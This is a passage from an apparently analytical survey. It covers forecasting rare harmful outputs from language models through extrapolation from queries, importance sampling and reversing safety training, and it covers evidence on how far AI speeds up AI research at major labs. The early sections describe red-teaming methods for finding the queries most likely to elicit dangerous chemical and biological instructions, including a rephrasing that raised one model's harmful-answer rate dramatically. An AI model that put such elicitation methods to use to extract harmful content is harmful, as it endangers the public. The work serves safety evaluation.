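Here *Q(n)* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The researchers estimate *c* and *k* from the ten highest values in their test.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts the same proportional reduction for each further tenfold increase. One query in 10,000 should therefore exceed 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. Testers can thus use 1,000 queries to anticipate a higher-probability query they have not yet seen.

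#### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

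The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong, and one cannot tell from a single forecast which is the case.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key information anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

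The largest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold, but popular models answer billions of queries a day. The method also relies on future queries resembling the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that one rephrasing of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the model Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

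#### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

The extrapolation depends on good estimates of small probabilities, which take many answers to obtain by ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the change. If 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimated rate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. In their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

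*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measures even rarer failures. Its method compares a model before and after safety training and exaggerates the difference in reverse until failures become common. It then calculates how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back towards the safer model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of answers to measure by direct sampling. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. These tests used small models and narrow failures, such as writing a line of code that compares two passwords insecurely.

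### What outside observers lack

Almost all these methods need more than the ability to send questions to a finished model.

| Method | What it needs | What outsiders usually have for closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scoring | Probabilities of possible answers | Final answers |
| Checkpoint tests | Copies saved throughout training | The released version |
| Progress measures | Parameters, checkpoints and a known precursor | None of these |
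| Fine-tuning | Weaker models from the same series, their pretraining loss and examples of the task | Sometimes a fine-tuning service, but rarely the loss |
| Predicting from other models | Scores from many models and, for forecasts from compute, compute figures | Scores, but few recent compute figures |
| Extrapolating rare behaviours | Realistic user queries, plus token probabilities or a large sampling budget | Public or invented queries |
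| Importance sampling | Parameters | No parameters |
| Reversing safety training | Versions from before and after the training, with full token probabilities | Only the later version |

Open-weight models remove some of these obstacles, and a few developers also publish checkpoints. Howe examined public checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model from the research institute AllenAI. He found that after a billion tokens of training, the precursor to copying had formed but the ability was still absent. Public checkpoints are often far apart, and the next one he examined came 20 billion tokens later, so he could tell that the precursor came first but not how much warning it would have given.

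## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Outsiders also depend on companies for evidence of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A company can measure how much code AI writes, how much of the research AI does, or how much faster its models improve as a result. Code output can rise enormously while the pace of progress barely changes.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and does not help with the rest. The project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. In general,

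speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where *p* is the share of the original work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI made the same 80% a hundred times faster, the project would go 4.8 times as fast, and no improvement in that part could ever raise the figure above five. Extending the tenfold gain to 90% of the work would help more, giving a speed-up of 5.3.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from the company's own work, where human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code.

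### Code written by AI

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its models wrote a few percent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports a later figure of more than 90%, from a securities filing.

These shares are a poor guide to output. A company where AI writes 90% of the usual amount of code would report the same share as one where AI writes 90% of many times that amount. Code per engineer is more informative. METR researcher Kwa (2026) compares Anthropic's recent output with its roughly constant level from 2021 to 2024. The average contributor merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. According to the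 securities filing, output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

#### From more code to more research

Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out how large the gain in an individual's research output might be. His simplest model is

U = M^β

- *U* is how many times as much research one person gets done.
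- *M* is how many times as much code that person produces, in this case 8.
- *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI, which he assumes was half.

The result is √8, or 2.83. Each doubling of code output raises research output by only 41%, because research also requires other work. The model assumes that AI helps only with code, that a line of code is as useful as before, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

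Kwa then varied how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking about which experiment to run. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend 17% of their time on code. To produce eight times as much code, they would have to write it 23 times as fast, and their research output would rise 2.75-fold. If it is a good substitute, they would spend 83% of their time on code and have to write it 4.8 times as fast, and their output would rise 2.91-fold. In a version where AI helps less with high-stakes code, output would rise between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold.

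The bottleneck formula gives a lower estimate because it is based on a fixed list of tasks. If coding is half of that list, faster coding can at most double both the pace and the code output. An eightfold rise in code output therefore suggests that Anthropic's staff are also doing things they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

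People disagree about how much this extra work is worth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader objected that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of what they submit. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use AI for barely useful projects, such as redoing a study's entire statistical method for a single check.

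AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long, the middle of that range, its useful output has risen 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher is about twofold. Kwa's best estimate is 2.5-fold, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

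The third-quarter figure makes this method much less reliable. Kwa's results varied so little because M happened to be close to e², or about 7.4, where the choice of substitution assumption matters least. With M at 45, his simplest model gives a gain of 6.7, but the gain is 3.7 if code is a poor substitute for other work and 12 if it is a good one. The simplest model also implies that researchers became more than twice as productive in a single quarter. More likely, much of the additional code has little value, or the filing counts code differently.

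### Research done by AI

One way to measure the speedup is to ask researchers directly how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, without burning out. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat less than fourfold, since many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

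A survey by METR (2026) found a smaller effect. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suggests that its staff may have been thinking of its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

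#### The 26% estimate

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research and development Claude leads. The work followed four steps, according to the Chinese-language report IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
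3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

AI leads a task if it can do most of the task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. By this definition, Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

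The main weakness is that Claude both collected the evidence and rated it. If Claude models tend to overestimate AI's contribution, the second model could repeat the first one's mistake. A constant bias wouldn't change the direction of the trend, but if a newer model rated more generously, the ratings could rise even if AI's contribution hadn't. Anthropic could check for this by asking people to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to bring in outside evaluators, who would monitor these figures with access similar to that of the company's internal risk teams.

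The rise from 1% to 26% also depends on where the scale sets the boundary between collaboration and leadership. If AI was already doing much of the work on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across that boundary within months. The share of tasks that AI leads may therefore have grown much faster than AI's contribution to research.

#### Research judgement

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. In one test, Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and do not represent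 gains in real training.

To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed models only the earlier part of each session and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

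The test favoured the models because Anthropic had chosen moments when people did badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence than either score alone, though it again depends on using Claude to evaluate Claude models.

Time horizons do not measure how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) notes that if a model's time horizon doubles, people may have to intervene half as often, but each failure will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate the speedup, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the remaining work themselves.

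### The overall pace of progress

Even if researchers get much more done, progress may speed up less, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

R&D speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute stays constant, a 2.83-fold gain per researcher speeds up progress 1.77-fold, and doubling the pace requires a 3.5-fold gain. But compute is growing (tripling each year, according to Kwa), and by this formula that would increase the pace 1.6-fold annually without any help from AI. All these results depend on the formula's exponents, which are one researcher's estimate.

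A company can compare its current pace of research with its pace a year ago, or with the pace it would have now without AI. Anthropic has used the second comparison. In April 2026, it described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, it reported that its research was significantly faster because of AI but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

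A threshold based on how much AI speeds up progress, compared with progress without AI, can miss a large acceleration. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold over two years while the gain per researcher reaches 3.5. Progress would then be 5.1 times as fast as before, although AI would have only doubled its speed. METR instead compared current progress with past progress, and estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

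#### Google DeepMind's conflicting evidence

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

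This is good evidence that a company can automate most of its coding without a visible acceleration. But AI may still have contributed. If improvements become harder to find over time, a company might need more and more help from AI just to maintain a steady pace.

A few weeks later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

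Both accounts could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly in the autumn, or if AI produced a large part of the gains without speeding up progress. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on a series of measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was describing causes in an interview. Updating the index to include the November models would show whether the trend has changed.

### Productivity experiments

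A randomised trial can measure AI's effect without relying on people's impressions. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each of a series of software tasks. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they had little experience with AI tools. The result is therefore weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's staff work with AI in 2026, but it is a strong reason to doubt the surveys.

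Repeating the experiment with better models has proved difficult. Kwa notes that developers' preference for using AI prevented METR from running a later trial. If researchers include only people willing to work without AI, they may leave out those who benefit most from it. If participants can choose which tasks to submit, they may hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. In either case, the trial would underestimate the gain.

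Records of people's actual work with AI tend to overstate the gain across all their work, because people tend to give AI the tasks it does well, including some they would never have done themselves. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code to see whether they could provide an upper limit on the gain.

Another option is to test whether models can replace an employee on ordinary tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Models that fall short of it could still save employees a lot of time.

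### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests provide evidence that does not depend on AI companies. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. The contest resembles real pretraining research on a tiny scale, and developers have since used Muon, an optimiser invented for the contest, to train large models.

METR analysed the contest's record history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Shallow or moderately difficult ideas accounted for about 21-fold of this, including a 30% gain from switching to a newly released software library. This suggests that a model can contribute to AI research without deep insights.

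Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR did not rate any of the four ideas as deep, but recent human ideas were similar, so four cases cannot show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's. One agent found that the software had been ignoring one of its settings, a fault people had missed for months. The documentation does not show how much guidance the agents received, how much computing power they used or how many attempts failed.

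#### Comparing costs

METR later ran its own agents on the contest to compare their costs with those of people. It defines an expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better investment only below that budget.

Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then started six agent runs from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000.

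At a horizon of $3,000, the agent had cut the training time by 1.2%, about as much as people could for the same money. METR concluded that agents working alone did not dramatically affect progress in this contest. Its cost estimates are very rough. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a more efficient set-up might have done better. The models' developers may also have trained them on this contest, which would make the agents look stronger than they are on new research problems. METR did not test people and agents working together, which is how most AI companies use agents.

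Newer models may have much longer expenditure horizons. If these horizons grew rapidly across several such contests, that would be a useful early sign that AI can do research more cheaply than people. Agents may eventually outperform people at any budget, at which point the measure would stop working.

### What companies disclose

Toner and colleagues' workshop produced a list of indicators for tracking how much AI automates AI research. The table shows the six they considered especially valuable.

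| Indicator | Especially easy to collect? | Example of public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take people a long time | Yes | METR's time horizons |
| Completing messy tasks, such as those with vague goals | No | Epoch AI's tests on its own work |
| Learning new facts and skills on the fly | No | Few measures exist |
| Size and difficulty of the tasks companies give to AI | No | Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% |
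| Pace of progress in AI research | Yes | OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss |
| Researchers' own impressions | Yes | Anthropic's staff survey |

Companies could indicate how difficult the tasks they delegate to AI are by reporting how often people have to step in and what share of improvements would earn AI first authorship on a paper. They could also report how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, which would show how much managers trust its judgement.

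Toner and colleagues also rank research tasks from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. When they published the list in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Evidence of progress on the hardest tasks may appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next.

Another sign would be a change in what human researchers do. If they keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do, people may remain essential even as AI takes over their old tasks. A fixed list of tasks, like the one behind Anthropic's estimate, would omit this new work unless the company updated it regularly.

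Toner and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence from inside companies comes from voluntary and patchy disclosures, and that early transparency laws did little to change this. Companies have little incentive to collect the data, and publishing it could help their competitors. Companies that do publish may choose figures that attract investors.

The figures published since then are hard to compare. Google's 88% is the share of code changes that needed a person, while Anthropic's 26% is the share of research and development that Claude led under human supervision. These figures can't show which company has automated more of its research.

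Outside reviewers can see more evidence than the public but may not be able to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

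## Telling a feedback loop from a one-time jump

In a feedback loop, better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. If the faster research more than offsets this growing difficulty, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last. Otherwise, AI's help speeds up progress for a while, and then the effect fades.

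### When progress feeds on itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed for METR whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Economists often describe research with a formula like this one:

g = k · L^a · C^(1−a) · S^(−d)

- *S* is software efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power.
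- *g* is the growth rate of S.
- *L* is research labour, including the work that AI does.
- *C* is the computing power available for experiments.
- *a*, between 0 and 1, is how much research depends on labour as opposed to experiments.
- *d* is how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- *k* is a constant.

Suppose AI does nearly all the research labour, and the amount it does grows in proportion to S^m. If the company gets no additional compute, g is proportional to S^(am − d). The acceleration sustains itself if

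a · m > d

and each doubling of S then takes 2^(−(am − d)) times as long as the one before.

Small differences in these numbers can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If a is 0.5 and m is 1, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last when d is 0.18, and 7% less when d is 0.4. When d is 0.6, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

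The main argument against a lasting acceleration is that experiments need computing power, which AI researchers can't produce by working faster. If d is 0.4 and research depends more on experiments, so that a is 0.3 instead of 0.5, each doubling again takes 7% longer than the last. The formula may still overstate the pace of research, because it allows labour to make up for any shortage of compute. With a at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the pace. But if a company has enough chips to test only ten ideas a week, a thousand ideas instead of a hundred may help very little.

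One reply to this argument is that better researchers can choose more informative experiments, more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and companies keep buying chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders cannot judge how good the evidence is.

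AI can also cause a one-time jump. Suppose a new AI tool triples a company's research labour and then never improves, while staff and compute keep growing at their old rates. With a at 0.5 and d at 0.4, software at first improves 1.7 times as fast as before. As new ideas get harder to find, the pace falls back to its old level, and software ends up about four times as efficient as it would have been without the tool. Evidence that AI has sped up research is therefore not enough to show that the speed-up will keep growing.

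### Fifteen months into an acceleration

Suppose capability takes 6 months to double, and each later doubling takes 20% less time. The doublings take 6, 4.8 and 3.84 months, and so on. All of them together would fit within

6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months.

The table compares this series with a steady trend of one doubling every six months.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Doublings on the steady trend | Difference |
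|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 2.44 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 2.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 3.36 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 22.1 | 3.69 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 26.8 | 4.46 | 5.54 |

Capability cannot double infinitely many times in 30 months. Limits on chips, electricity, data and training time would stop the series earlier. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, while the fourth doubling in the series already takes only 3.1 months. Later doublings would have to come mostly from changes that do not need a new run of that size.

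After three doublings, nearly half of the 30 months have passed, but the series is only 0.56 of a doubling above the steady trend, or about 1.5 times the predicted capability. A one-time jump of that size would produce the same result. The gap is also small compared with real measurement errors. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.6 doublings wide, more than six times that gap.

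A lasting but constant speed-up, with capability doubling every 4.9 months, would also fit the total. Six months later, capability would have reached 4.0 doublings with a one-time jump, 4.2 with the constant faster pace, and 5.2 with the feedback loop. With good measurements, an analyst could probably recognise the feedback loop by then, but more than two-thirds of the 30 months would have passed.

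Looking at the time between doublings instead of the total would help only if the analyst could date the doublings precisely. That time keeps shrinking in a feedback loop, whereas a jump shortens it only once. In this series, the second doubling takes just 1.2 months less than the first, and the third about one month less than the second. Companies often go longer than that between major models, so the dates of the doublings would be too uncertain to show the pattern.

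### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fit a trend to OpenAI's pretraining loss and found that it improved seven times as fast after February 2026, at 0.156 per year compared with 0.022 before. Techkoll reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up range from about fourfold to tenfold, depending on how it fits the trend. AI that had taken over much of OpenAI's pretraining research could cause such a break, but so could delayed work, more computing power or a measurement problem.

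#### Delayed work

gw's explanation centres on a model known as Spud, which OpenAI completed around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that the company then trained larger models with computing power it had been unable to use well. By gw's estimate, Spud came five to six months before the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves enough time for another large training run. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation that any other has to beat.

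A delay in releasing improvements could make steady progress look like a break. By a rough calculation, loss falls by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, at 0.156 a year, compared with about 0.04 in the two years before it. If OpenAI had released the same improvements evenly over the whole period, loss would have fallen by about 0.06 a year, with no break.

Anthropic's loss curve gives this explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Anthropic was also automating much of its work, so if AI-driven research were the main cause of OpenAI's break, one might expect a similar break at Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the companies measure loss on different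 texts.

#### More compute and measurement problems

A larger training run usually lowers loss even if the developer's methods have not improved, so a steeper curve could mean only that OpenAI began using more compute to train each model. OpenAI's plot of loss against dates cannot show whether this happened. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the recent models fell on the same curve as the older ones, more compute would explain the break. If they had much lower loss than the old curve predicts, OpenAI's methods or data must have improved.

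The measurement could exaggerate the break. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokens it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokens are longer than the old ones, failing to correct for them could have hidden some real improvement that year and made the earlier slope look too flat. That error could not explain why loss fell so quickly two years later.

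The test text may also be a problem, because all of it is OpenAI's own code. Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, loss on code could fall much faster than loss on other writing. Testing the same 13 models on novels, scientific papers and ordinary conversation would show how general the improvement was.

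OpenAI's own expectations are weak evidence against AI-driven research as the main cause. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), its chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, so he apparently does not think that burst has already happened.

#### Why the capability indices show no break

Pretraining loss probably reflects at least part of what makes a model intelligent, so a break this large should also appear in capability indices. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows one. On 5 December, METR hypothesized that scores also depend on how well a model uses additional output tokens. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between that skill and low loss, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly.

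Earlier models show that these two can change separately. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article for several OpenAI and Anthropic models, along with capability scores on Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
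| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored below two of the other models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

METR's explanation could account for the missing break, but only if two changes offset each other. Suppose the index was rising by 14 points a year, with 1 point from lower loss and 13 from better use of output tokens. If the contribution from loss grew sevenfold, to 7 points, the contribution from output tokens would have to fall from 13 to 7 at about the same time to keep the total at 14. This could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but there is no public evidence that it did.

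The indices could also have missed a small break. If the other contribution stayed at 13, the total would rise to 20 points a year. Nine months later, the best model would be 4.5 points above the old trend, which is less than the width of the 90% interval for a leading model on Epoch AI's index (about 6 points). OpenAI's base models very probably improved faster in 2026, but so far this is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

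### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is more direct because the researchers saw private data and looked for the cause of the acceleration. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the review, from August to October 2026. According to Lorica, the team examined training compute, staffing data, employee surveys, and results for released and unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees, Lorica reported. METR wrote that Anthropic also supplied separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, including the compute used for each.

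The review estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based mainly on the company's own version of the capability index. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says this compares the 12 months to October 2026 with the previous 12 months. Mowshowitz gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. Since the break, the index has risen by about 29 points a year.

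The estimate is imprecise. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Mowshowitz gives about 1.3 to 3. The central estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less certain that Anthropic's models have improved as quickly on other work.

#### A jump, an acceleration or both

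The public models alone fit a one-time jump fairly well, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone could see a single step at Claude Mythos Preview with progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because they continue the faster trend. Anthropic's documentation for a Claude Haiku model gives an estimated speed-up of about 1.7. Including the most recent unreleased models raises the estimate to about 1.9.

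A mixture of the two remains possible. For example, dprkay fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, or 1.69 times if the faster pace starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available. dprkay thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. If this is right, the pace was still rising, as a feedback loop would predict. But dprkay warns that the errors are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

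The size of the Mythos jump is hard to explain by feedback alone. Forecasting AI Futures converted it into 2.9 doublings of the time horizon in two months, which would have raised the horizon from about 12 hours to 87. In the series above, capability grows by only about a third of a doubling in the first two months. The jump looks more like the result of an unusually large model or a new method, unless Anthropic's version of the index exaggerates its size.

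Two of the unreleased models add little information about the trend. They have the same dates as public models, from which dprkay infers that they are versions of the same pretrained models. Their scores differ from those of the public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on which model series is measured. A line through recent Opus models, which are smaller than Mythos, rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos series. If both trends continued, the Opus models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up because Anthropic can now train it on outputs from Mythos, a technique called distillation. If so, an analyst who followed only Opus would mistake a temporary catch-up for faster progress overall.

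#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster pace began.

If 80% refers to the additional pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress from 1 to 2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes current progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). This agrees with Anthropic's estimate of at least 1.5, which Mowshowitz cites from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

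Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. dprkay points out that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the review mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the most important factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic also redacted.

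On the other hand, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that the researchers interpreted ambiguous data to fit their beliefs.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-driven research, but agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

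#### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the redacted evidence. She calculated how much faster software would have to improve to double the overall pace of progress. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, and AI-driven research mainly speeds up software. If software accounts for between half and two-thirds of progress, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 because she was unsure how large the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI.

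She then assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so a is 0.5 in the formula above. With the same compute, making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast would then require 4 to 9 times as much labour, which is the square of the speedup. After several months at the faster pace, the remaining ideas are harder, so she raised her estimate to about 10 times. Greenblatt's simpler formula, which leaves out the growing difficulty of ideas, implied only a 3.5-fold gain.

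Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is only modest support, because people have previously misjudged how much AI helps them and Cotra considers her own estimate very uncertain. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The review alone cannot support that forecast, because a doubling of the pace does not show whether the next improvement will come faster.

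### One speed-up per company

nostalgebraist, who traced the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index to OpenAI, offers an explanation of Anthropic's break that involves no feedback loop. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024. It sped up about twofold in late 2025, which is visible even in the public index and without any unreleased models.

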